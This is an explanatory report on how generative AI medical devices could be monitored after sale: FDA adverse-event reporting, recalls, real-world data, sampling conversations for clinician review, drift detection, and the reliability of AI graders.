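A device that stays the same can become less accurate when patients or clinical practice change. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for instance because a clinic starts to see older patients. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, gives the examples of a laboratory that buys a new analyser or changes its reference intervals, the ranges it treats as normal. Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input, as when a new guideline recommends a different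 treatment.

Concept drift could be common in medicine. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on 1,709 revisions to recommendations across successive versions of 275 guidelines, and the models often failed to take up the changes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were less accurate on more recent guidelines. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. This may be because older recommendations appear more often in the training data. If so, a model could be out of date on some subjects on its first day of sale.

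The harm a device causes also depends on how many of its errors people catch. The radiologists in Nina Kottler's study caught roughly four in five of the clinically significant errors in the AI's drafts. If they came to trust the drafts and caught only half, the number of errors reaching patients would more than double, even if the AI stayed the same.

Reliance could instead fall if users lost confidence and ignored good advice. Some users also have little ability to check the advice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the FDA is concerned about this inability to check in devices that take measurements, process signals or analyse laboratory samples.

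### When variation is a smaller problem

Manufacturers can remove much of the variation between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at a temperature of 0, on their own hardware, their models gave the same output every time, so they had to raise the temperature to get any variation to measure. At 0.05, the agents still sometimes sent an order to the wrong part of the record system. But whenever an agent placed an order on more than one run of a task, the order's clinical content was the same each time.

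For written answers, much of the remaining variation may be harmless. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that at a temperature of 0.2, small models almost always worded their answers differently between runs, but the meaning stayed close, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. But two answers can score as very similar and still give different doses.

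A model's average score can stay stable across repeated runs even when some of its individual answers change. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) put the same clinical questions to recent models three times and checked whether they supported their claims with verbatim quotes. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.4%. Such stability helps a manufacturer estimate a device's overall error rate, but it is less useful to an individual patient, whose answer may still vary. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (2026), a study of knee replacement, three runs had similar overall results, but any two disagreed on 14 to 20 of 408 classifications.

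Limiting what a device can output is more effective than adjusting its randomness. UpDoc, for example, leaves the insulin dose to fixed rules. A device could also turn a spoken glucose reading into a number and ask the patient to confirm it on screen. Its manufacturer could then count errors much as it would for a conventional device. If the manufacturer also ran a fixed version of the model on its own computers, the device might need little more monitoring than ordinary software. Requiring the same monitoring for every device that contains a language model would therefore be hard to justify.

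These measures do not make a device correct. If a model with no randomness answers a question wrongly, it gives the same wrong answer every time. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that some models repeated a wrong answer to a clinical question however the researchers phrased it. A low temperature also does not make a model less sensitive to wording. Strict limits on output cannot be used for the open-ended chatbots that prompted the FDA's consultation, because those chatbots are meant for free conversation.

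A supposedly fixed version of a model may also change if another company hosts it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a non-medical experiment that gave very different results in May and June 2026, although it used the same dated version of GPT-4o both times. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had updated the model without notice. This is weak evidence, from one experiment with eight repetitions each month, but a manufacturer in the same position would also have had to guess the cause.

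If a manufacturer manages to freeze a model, the model's medical knowledge stops at that point while medical practice keeps changing. A chatbot frozen in 2026 could still give 2026 advice in 2029. The manufacturer could correct this by giving the model newer guidelines to consult, but that would change the device, and the earlier test results might no longer apply.

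## What do existing reports and real-world data reveal about AI devices in use?

After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns of most problems through reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. It works best when something visibly breaks, but people may not recognize a wrong answer as a fault when it is written in fluent prose.

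Nearly all the published evidence concerns conventional AI, such as software that reads scans. It helps in judging how well the monitoring system detects AI errors, but it cannot be used to estimate how often medical chatbots harm people.

### Who must report, and by when

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page sets out the duties of manufacturers and of "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres.

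| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries to which the device may have contributed, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
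| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The deadlines run from the day the manufacturer or facility becomes aware of the event. User facilities do not have to report malfunctions, and doctors' offices do not count as user facilities. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) notes that individual clinicians, patients and carers may report voluntarily.

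A manufacturer may first hear of an event through a complaint, which the FDA defines as any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device on the market is deficient, for example in its safety or performance. The manufacturer must keep a file of complaints and assess whether each one describes a reportable event. According to RAPS, more than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, so the FDA mostly sees events that a manufacturer heard about and judged reportable.

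The agency publishes the reports in MAUDE, a database anyone can search. But the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page warns against using it to work out how often a device causes harm, compare devices or follow trends. Many events go unreported, reports contain errors, and nobody knows how many times people used each device. Twenty reports could come from a dangerous product with 1,000 users or a very safe one with 10 million.

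The FDA has launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform to publish reports on all the products it regulates in real time, and planned to move device reports onto it by the end of May 2026. In mid-July, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a working database with monthly updates. Faster publication would help researchers, but it wouldn't address the problem of unreported events.

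A reported fault may lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer removes or corrects a product that breaks the law. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies normally start recalls themselves. The company investigates the cause, and the FDA checks its reasoning. In rare cases, the agency can order a recall when a company fails to act. Users can sometimes keep using a recalled device, according to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*. For software, the correction may be an update.

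### Following one mistake through the system

Suppose the FDA has authorised a chatbot that tells people how urgently they need care. A 58-year-old man types that his chest has felt tight since he carried some boxes upstairs. The chatbot replies that he has probably strained a muscle and should rest. Two days later he has a heart attack, which he survives with permanent heart damage. This is a serious injury, so the manufacturer would have to report it if it knew that the chatbot might have contributed.

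But the company has no reason to suspect a problem. The software did not crash or display an error, and the exchange looks like thousands of others on the company's servers. The man had no reason to doubt the advice when he read it, and afterwards he may blame himself for waiting.

A man who consults a chatbot about chest pain might wait two days before going to hospital, where staff treat a blocked artery. Their notes may record the two days of pain, but they probably won't mention the chatbot unless somebody asks why he waited. Even then, the chatbot may not have caused the delay, since he might have stayed at home whatever it told him.

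If the app did not save the conversation, no one can check whether he mentioned sweating or arm pain. The manufacturer could enter his question again, but the chatbot's answers vary, so this time it might advise calling an ambulance.

A few weeks later he tells his family doctor the whole story. Neither he nor the doctor's office has a duty to report it. The hospital's ten working days to tell the manufacturer would start only when its staff learned that a device may have played a part, and the manufacturer's 30 days have not started either.

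One email to the company could still get the case reported, because it would count as a complaint that the company would have to assess. Someone would then have to choose a code for the problem, most likely "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". That code appears 156,996 times in the FDA's count for reports received between April and August 2026, which covers devices of every kind. A few dozen chatbot cases would not stand out in that category, so someone would have to read the written descriptions to find them.

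In a real case from 2019, described by Babic and colleagues, the reporting system did pick up a missed heart problem. A patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a product that analyses scans of the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the earlier result was a false negative. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the mistake to one of its human analysts, not the software. The investigation was helped by three things that the chatbot case lacks: a definite result on file, a later scan that contradicted it, and a company that knew about both.

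### What reports about AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic assessment of how the FDA tracks AI devices after sale. They linked 823 devices cleared through the 510(k) route to 943 MAUDE reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Their makers may just be more conscientious about reporting, so these products are not necessarily worse than others.

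Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found adverse events reported for only 5.2% of them. This might mean that the devices are safe, or that people do not recognise AI errors or stop using an unhelpful tool without reporting it. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who ignore a useless triage system. The doctors have no particular reason to tell the manufacturer, which then has nothing to report to the FDA.

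The existing reports leave out much of the information an investigator would want. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Seventy-three percent did not indicate whether the person who first reported the problem was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. A researcher therefore could not tell whether errors were concentrated in one hospital and would often struggle to tell whether they began after a software update.

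The categories are unreliable too. Manufacturers had filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions, but several of these were user errors, such as using expired test strips. Only two reports were filed as deaths, and in both cases the family did not connect the death with the device. Judged by report count, a hospital platform for monitoring patients remotely would look like one of the safest products in the sample, with just two reports. In both, the platform had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people, which caused no serious harm but could kill someone if it happened again.

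*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises an older analysis in which Lyell and colleagues reviewed 266 reports on devices with machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. These are shares of reports, so they do not measure the risk to a patient who uses such a device.

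Some errors would be invisible even if every report were perfect. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overestimates the group's risk, but no single patient's result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Similarly, if a chatbot became slightly too reassuring about chest pain, the error could be detected only by comparing many conversations with what later happened to the patients.

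The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks the FDA to add AI-specific fields to its report forms, including one for differences between the training data and the patients a device is used on. These fields would make reports more useful, but they would not have helped in the case of the man with chest pain, because no one reported it.

Late reporting is another weakness, and it affects devices of every kind. A 2025 BMJ study led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University School of Medicine examined about 4.4 million adverse event reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers submitted 71% on time and 13.6% late, according to MedTech Dive, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Two-thirds of the late reports were more than five months late, and three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports. Among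 reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

Manufacturers can also bundle some events into summary reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer BMJ study of these summaries. About 11% of them wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events, and 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. This matters for AI because 552 of the 903 AI devices in a study of recalls, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), qualify for a summary scheme for malfunctions.

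### What recalls add

Recalls are better evidence of a real fault than a single report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing. In three studies, about 5% to 6% of AI devices had been recalled. Ren and colleagues found 43 recalled devices among 903, or 4.8%, and Lin and colleagues found 5.8%. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found 60 among 950, or 6.3% (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, with a recall that covered several devices counted once for each.

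Software causes a much larger share of recalls for AI devices than for other devices. Chen and colleagues analysed 162 recalls of AI devices and found software-related causes in 46%, compared with 9% for 510(k) devices as a whole. Manufacturers were still investigating the cause of another 23%, so the true share could be higher. Lee and colleagues found that errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common problem, accounting for 109 of the 182 recalls in their data.

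Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. They suggest that premarket review may miss early failures. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but after adjustment the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

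Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each device in their study. Their table of device characteristics shows that they found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and a matching MAUDE report for only 14. They matched records by name and may have missed some, and their data don't show whether a report came before the recall. About two-thirds of these recalls still seem to have happened without any public warning in the FDA's main database. The manufacturers may have found the faults in their own tests or through complaints that they did not consider reportable.

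These figures are a weak basis for predicting how often companies would recall chatbots. In Ren and colleagues' sample, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Pure software may well be safer, since it has no battery or casing to fail, but it is also easier to fix without public notice. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a study like theirs would miss a correction to a chatbot's advice on chest pain if the manufacturer treated it as a routine update.

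### Other records of a device in use

Several kinds of real-world data besides adverse event reports could reveal unreported errors, although each records only part of what happened.

**Conversation logs** provide the most direct evidence of a device's errors. A reviewer can read what the patient typed and what the device replied, including how its advice changed over a long exchange. Logs also provide the total number of conversations, which MAUDE lacks. But they normally end when the patient closes the app. A reviewer can judge that "rest" was bad advice for the symptoms described, but can't see whether the patient later had a heart attack. Logs also omit any symptoms the patient didn't mention. Because they contain intimate details in free text that are hard to remove completely, a manufacturer may store the logs only briefly or limit who can read them.

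Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers compared its advice with clinical records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the recommendation also appeared in the final notes. In another 118 visits, an existing risk was fully mitigated. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and it recorded no serious adverse events that researchers linked to the tool. This is some of the most direct evidence about a generative tool in routine care. A company that counted only harmful outputs would have overestimated the danger to patients, but tracking only treatment failure would have missed the harmful advice.

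**Electronic health records** can supply the missing outcomes, such as diagnoses, test results and admissions, and can reveal a gradual decline in a device's performance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over time. That health system could compare the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. The maker of a chatbot that people use at home would first have to match each conversation to a medical record, which requires the patient's identity and the hospital's cooperation.

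The match would also be incomplete. Suppose a chatbot reassures 1,000 people with chest pain, and 10 of them have a heart attack within a month. Six go to a hospital that shares its records, three go elsewhere, and one dies at home. The manufacturer would calculate a heart attack rate of 0.6% when the true rate was 1%. It would still not know how many of the ten would have been harmed less with better advice. To find out, it would have to compare them with similar people who received different advice, but people who consult a chatbot may differ from those who call a doctor.

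**Registries** collect data in a standard format from many hospitals, which can reveal differences between sites and problems too rare for one hospital to recognise. Ong and colleagues point to ASSESS-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology set up to track how AI products perform after deployment. Some other "registries" only list products and contain no performance data. A registry represents only the hospitals that join. The American Hospital Association says that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, lack the staff for ongoing measurement, so the sites most likely to struggle with a device may be missing. A radiology registry would not cover a patient who used a chatbot at home.

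**User complaints** can reveal problems no one thought to test for, such as a confusing instruction or a reply that frightened someone. But they depend on the user noticing a problem, and a falsely reassured patient may be satisfied. They can also be hard to follow up. In one case reviewed by Babic and colleagues, the maker of the glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help troubleshoot it. The number of complaints may also rise after a news story or fall when users give up on a product, even if its accuracy stays the same.

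Clinicians are not much more reliable as a source of reports. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices in general. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys.

**Clinician overrides**, in which a clinician rejects or changes a device's output, require no extra paperwork if the software records them. A sudden rise in overrides at one hospital is a good reason to investigate. But an override shows only that the clinician disagreed, and the device may have been right. A low override rate doesn't show that a device is accurate either, because clinicians sometimes follow bad advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment with 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI advice lowered diagnostic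 accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. They also cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts become more frequent, so fatigue alone can raise the override rate. Devices that advise patients directly have no clinician to override them.

### What the FDA accepts as real-world evidence

The FDA issued guidance on real-world evidence for devices in 2017 and has since revised it. Under the guidance, the agency favours no particular source of data and assesses whether the data are relevant, meaning they can answer the regulatory question, and reliable, meaning they were collected and checked well enough to trust the result. The same data can meet these criteria for one purpose but not another. Complete chatbot logs, for example, might be good evidence of how often the device fails to recommend emergency care but poor evidence of how many patients were harmed as a result.

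The FDA says it already grants some manufacturers exemptions that let them base adverse event reports on registries, health records or insurance claims, and it marks these reports in MAUDE with a code beginning "RWD". Such reports could capture injuries that nobody complained about. They would work less well for the man with chest pain, because his hospital record and insurance claim would show a heart attack but probably not the chatbot's advice. To connect the two, someone would need the hospital's record and the chat transcript, which only the manufacturer might have kept.

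## How would a device's performance be monitored in practice?

The discussion paper describes three ways to monitor a device after sale: repeating the premarket tests, asking clinicians to read a sample of real conversations, and looking for drift in the device's data. In *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm WSGR reports that all three would rely on criteria or thresholds set in advance. The FDA has not suggested any figures. To see what they might be, suppose the chatbot that tells people how urgently they need care has 50,000 conversations a month.

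### Repeating the premarket tests

According to WSGR, re-benchmarking against the premarket thresholds would happen on a fixed schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model. This is the cheapest method because it needs no patient data and the correct answers are already recorded.

Suppose the chatbot must send at least 285 of the 300 emergencies in its benchmark (95%) to emergency care. If its long-run success rate is 95.5%, it will still fail the test by chance more than a quarter of the time. A manufacturer that ran the test monthly would investigate an unchanged device three or four times a year.

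Comparing the results case by case is more informative. Suppose the chatbot passed 291 cases before sale and passes 284 now, with 10 cases going from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. If the device had not changed, each of those 13 cases would have been equally likely to move in either direction, and 10 or more of them would go from pass to fail about 5% of the time. That would be a good reason to run the 10 newly failed cases many more times before deciding that the device has deteriorated.

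The benchmark also has to penalise excessive caution, or a device could pass by withholding diagnoses it should give. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models answered clinical questions with a standard prompt and with one that told them to list missing evidence and avoid a definite diagnosis without enough information. The second prompt reduced the rate of unsafe, overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. But on cases that contained enough information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash they fell from 75% to 17%, while GPT-5.5 lost only 2 percentage points. A manufacturer that tracked only unsafe answers would have recorded the new prompt as an improvement for every model. AI models did the grading, so the exact figures are provisional.

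Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises three problems with public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and unrepresentative cases. All three can affect a manufacturer's private benchmark too.

Contamination means that test cases have entered a model's training data, so the model may answer them from memory. Repeating the test increases this risk when another company hosts the foundation model, because the manufacturer sends that company the same questions each time. The manufacturer's engineers may also adjust the prompt until the failed cases pass. The score could then stay high while the chatbot gets worse at new cases.

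A benchmark is saturated when nearly every device gets close to full marks, which makes it hard to compare products or notice gradual decline. For example, a chatbot might keep recognising crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm long after it has started to miss heart attacks that cause only nausea and tiredness. Its score would not fall on a benchmark that contained only the obvious cases.

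Test cases can be unrepresentative of what patients type. A doctor writing a test case tends to include the patient's age, the duration of the symptoms and the relevant history, while a patient may type "chest feels weird, prob nothing".

One remedy for contamination is to keep the test cases secret. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain the test data, and WSGR adds that the data could be "sequestered", or withheld from the manufacturer. Another remedy is to replace some of the cases each time the device is tested and keep the rest for comparison with earlier results.

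The replacements could be synthetic. In the nightly test that Innolitics proposed in 2024, an AI model would write cases suited to each site. Synthetic cases are easy to produce in large numbers, but they imitate how patients write and may do so inaccurately. The FDA asks how manufacturers should account for the difference between synthetic and real data.

### Reading a sample of real conversations

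The second method uses real conversations, which contain odd phrasing and unexpected questions that test cases lack. Qualified clinicians independent of the manufacturer read a sample and judge each conversation against criteria written beforehand. The manufacturer calculates the share judged unsafe and acts if it is too high.

How many conversations must they read? Suppose the chatbot's normal rate of unsafe conversations is known to be 1%, and the manufacturer wants to notice if it rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the standard approximation for the sample size is:

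n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 800.

The number is large because unsafe conversations are rare. In 800 conversations, the reviewers would expect to find 8 unsafe ones at the old rate and 16 at the new rate, but chance makes both counts vary. If the manufacturer sets the alarm threshold at 13, it will have a false alarm in about 6% of periods and detect a doubling about 81% of the time. With a threshold of 14, those figures fall to about 3% and 73%.

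Smaller changes and rarer harms need much larger samples:

| Change in the unsafe rate | Conversations to review per period |
|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | About 240 |
| 1% to 2% | About 800 |
| 1% to 1.5% | About 2,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 8,000 |

These figures assume that the manufacturer knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,800 conversations in each sample.

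Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each month, a manufacturer has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The manufacturer should therefore respond to a first alarm by testing a second sample, and take more drastic action only if the second sample confirms the result or an error is serious enough to act on alone.

If each conversation takes five minutes to read, 800 take about 67 hours, or 133 if two clinicians read each one. A company with a successful product could afford that, but 8,000 a month would be much harder.

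A random sample can also miss a serious problem in a small group of patients. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's conversations are about chest pain, and an update raises the unsafe rate in that group from 1% to 20%. This would affect about 190 more people a month. But the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.38%, so the reviewers would expect to find 11 unsafe conversations in 800 instead of 8. If they also read 200 chest-pain conversations, they would expect about 40 unsafe ones instead of 2. The manufacturer would have to choose the groups in advance, and it would probably base them on dangers it already knew about.

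The reviewers are another source of error. In Afrasyab's study, three physicians graded answers without knowing which model had written them. In one set, two of them agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The third physician's kappa with the other two was only 0.51 to 0.57. In another set, grades had to be discarded from one physician, who had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers.

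A change of reviewers could therefore look like a change in the device. To tell the two apart, the manufacturer could mix in some conversations that the panel had graded months earlier. If the grades for those conversations changed, the reviewers' standards had probably changed too.

The published reviews of generative tools in the Kenyan clinics and at Radiology Partners found error rates much higher than 1%. The Kenyan rate was 7.8% of visits, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.5% to 9.2%. Changes are easier to detect when rates are higher, so about 160 reports would be enough to detect a doubling of the 4.8% rate at Radiology Partners. But each figure comes from a single study, so neither can show whether the tool got better or worse over time.

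### Looking for drift

The third method uses data from all or nearly all conversations. The manufacturer compares recent data with data from a baseline period and investigates when the difference exceeds a set threshold. FDA's 2025 request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, mentions detecting changes in inputs and outputs. A manufacturer could also track outcomes, meaning what happened to patients afterwards.

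The manufacturer might monitor the device's inputs by recording users' ages, their languages and the symptoms they mention, and testing whether the mix has changed. With 50,000 conversations a month, a standard statistical test will detect even trivial changes. For example, if the share of users over 65 rose from 10% to 10.5%, the test would show that a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

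A measure of the size of the change avoids this problem but can have the opposite one. The population stability index, which lenders use to check credit-scoring models, compares the share of people in each category before and after. For each category, it multiplies the change in the share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old. It then adds up the results. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little has changed. If the share of users over 65 doubled from 10% to 20%, the index would be:

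(0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.08

So a doubling of older users, who are more likely to have heart disease, would not raise an alarm. A manufacturer has to base its threshold on which changes matter clinically rather than on a general rule of thumb.

An alarm about a change in inputs is a reason to review some of the older patients' conversations. It does not prove there is a problem, because the chatbot may handle these patients well.

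The manufacturer could track the chatbot's outputs, such as how often it recommends emergency care, declines to answer or gives an unusually short reply. A common tool for this is the control chart, which plots a measure over time against limits it would rarely cross by chance alone.

Suppose the chatbot normally recommends emergency care in 8% of conversations. With about 1,670 conversations a day, the usual limits would be about 6% and 10%. If the rate suddenly fell to 5%, the chart would almost certainly show it the same day. If it fell to 7%, the daily rate would typically take two to three weeks to cross the lower limit, even though about 500 fewer people a month would be told to seek emergency care. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations from day to day, would usually detect this smaller fall in about a week.

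These charts are fast because nobody has to decide whether an answer was correct, but this also limits what they can show. A rise in emergency recommendations could be an appropriate response to a flu outbreak. The line could stay flat if the chatbot began sending more people with coughs to hospital and fewer with heart attacks, because the two errors could cancel out. And if a new guideline changes the right advice, the chart will stay steady if the chatbot keeps giving the old advice.

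Tracking outcomes comes closest to measuring harm, but the results arrive late. If the manufacturer counts heart attacks within 30 days of a conversation, and hospital records take another 60 days to arrive, it will wait three months for complete results from the first day of a fault. The chatbot will have another 150,000 conversations in that time.

Missing records can also look like drift. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's users who have a heart attack go to hospitals that share their records with the manufacturer. If some hospitals stop sharing and that figure falls to 30%, the heart attack rate the manufacturer calculates will halve, and the chatbot will appear to have become safer. The manufacturer therefore needs to track how complete its records are as well as the outcomes.

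### Using one AI model to check another

If clinicians read 800 of 50,000 conversations, more than 98% go unread. An AI model could read all 50,000. WSGR reports that the FDA asks about automated supervisors in Question 20, including how to evaluate them.

The main difficulty is that a fairly accurate grader still produces mostly false alarms when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose a grader flags 90% of unsafe conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). If 1% of conversations are unsafe, a month's results would be:

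| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Safe | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,925 | 47,075 | 50,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,925 flagged conversations, about 15%, are actually unsafe. How much the false alarms matter depends on how the manufacturer uses the flags. The grader is very useful to clinicians looking for errors, because about one in every six or seven conversations it flags is unsafe, compared with one in a hundred chosen at random. If the grader instead blocked replies before patients could read them, it would withhold safe advice from almost 2,500 people a month.

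The flags also make a poor estimate of the unsafe rate. The grader flagged 5.85% of conversations, nearly six times the true figure. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula corrects for this:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 1%. But the formula is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. Suppose the chatbot starts writing longer replies, and the grader's specificity falls from 95% to 94% without anyone noticing. The flag rate rises to 6.84%, and the formula gives an unsafe rate of about 2.2%. The manufacturer would conclude that the rate of unsafe conversations had more than doubled, although it was still 1%.

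It is safer to have clinicians check part of the grader's work every month. They might read 300 randomly chosen flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones. Suppose they find 46 unsafe conversations among the flagged ones and 1 among the unflagged. Scaling these up to all 50,000 conversations gives:

- flagged: 46/300 × 2,925 ≈ 449 unsafe
- unflagged: 1/500 × 47,075 ≈ 94 unsafe

The total is 543, or about 1.1%. The manufacturer does not need to know the grader's accuracy to make this estimate, and the estimate would remain valid if that accuracy changed. With a grader this good, the 800 human reviews give an estimate about as precise as 2,900 randomly chosen reviews would.

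Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the unflagged conversations. Even if the clinicians had found none unsafe among the 500, as many as 280 of the month's unflagged conversations could still have been unsafe. A manufacturer that reviewed only flagged conversations would not learn what its grader was missing.

### How well AI graders agree with clinicians

These calculations assume a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Evidence on real graders is mixed, and most of it comes from benchmark answers rather than devices in use.

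Afrasyab's main grader was GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. In a sample chosen to contain more unsafe answers than usual, it flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%. Its specificity was 55%, so it also flagged nearly half of the safe answers. If it performed the same way on the chatbot's 50,000 monthly conversations, it would flag almost 23,000 of them, and only about 2% of those would be unsafe.

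A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the first on 67% of 3,534 answers, with a kappa of just 0.19. In nearly all the disagreements, the first grader called the answer unsafe and the second called it safe. The two physicians whose grades the study kept sided with the second grader in all 46 disagreements they could judge. But Afrasyab's sample for measuring sensitivity included only one unsafe answer that Claude Sonnet 5 had scored, so how reliably it catches unsafe answers is unknown.

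The gap between the graders also depended on which model had written the answers. The first grader's unsafe rate was 54 percentage points higher than the second's for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. If a manufacturer switched foundation models, its flag rate could therefore rise or fall sharply for reasons that had little to do with safety. The manufacturer would need to check the grader against clinicians again after the switch.

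Other studies report closer agreement. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health AI agents that patients use, compared a panel of AI graders with licensed clinicians. Their scores were within one point of each other 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the quality they were grading. Agreement was lowest on clinical safety, where the AI graders were stricter by an average of 0.95 points. Strict graders waste reviewers' time but are less dangerous than lenient ones. A one-point difference can still decide whether an answer passes.

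High raw agreement between AI graders and clinicians can be misleading when unsafe answers are rare. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Diekmann and colleagues, which tested five open-source models as graders on 270 medical questions and found 68% to 99% agreement with human annotators across eight aspects of safety. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a grader that never flags anything will agree with clinicians 99% of the time. A manufacturer should therefore report the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately.

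The same caution applies to a proposal that Innolitics made to the FDA in 2024. Engineers and radiologists would audit an AI grader, which would need an acceptance rate above 95%, and a second AI model would check the grader. Innolitics argues that experts could then annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000. But the grader in the worked example is correct about 95% of the time overall, and 85% of its flags are still false.

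The broadest evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies. Researchers who compared AI graders with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, though it varied substantially between tasks. Only 5 of the 54 studies on clinical decision support were mainly about clinical safety and quality. According to the review, AI graders may also be biased towards longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models.

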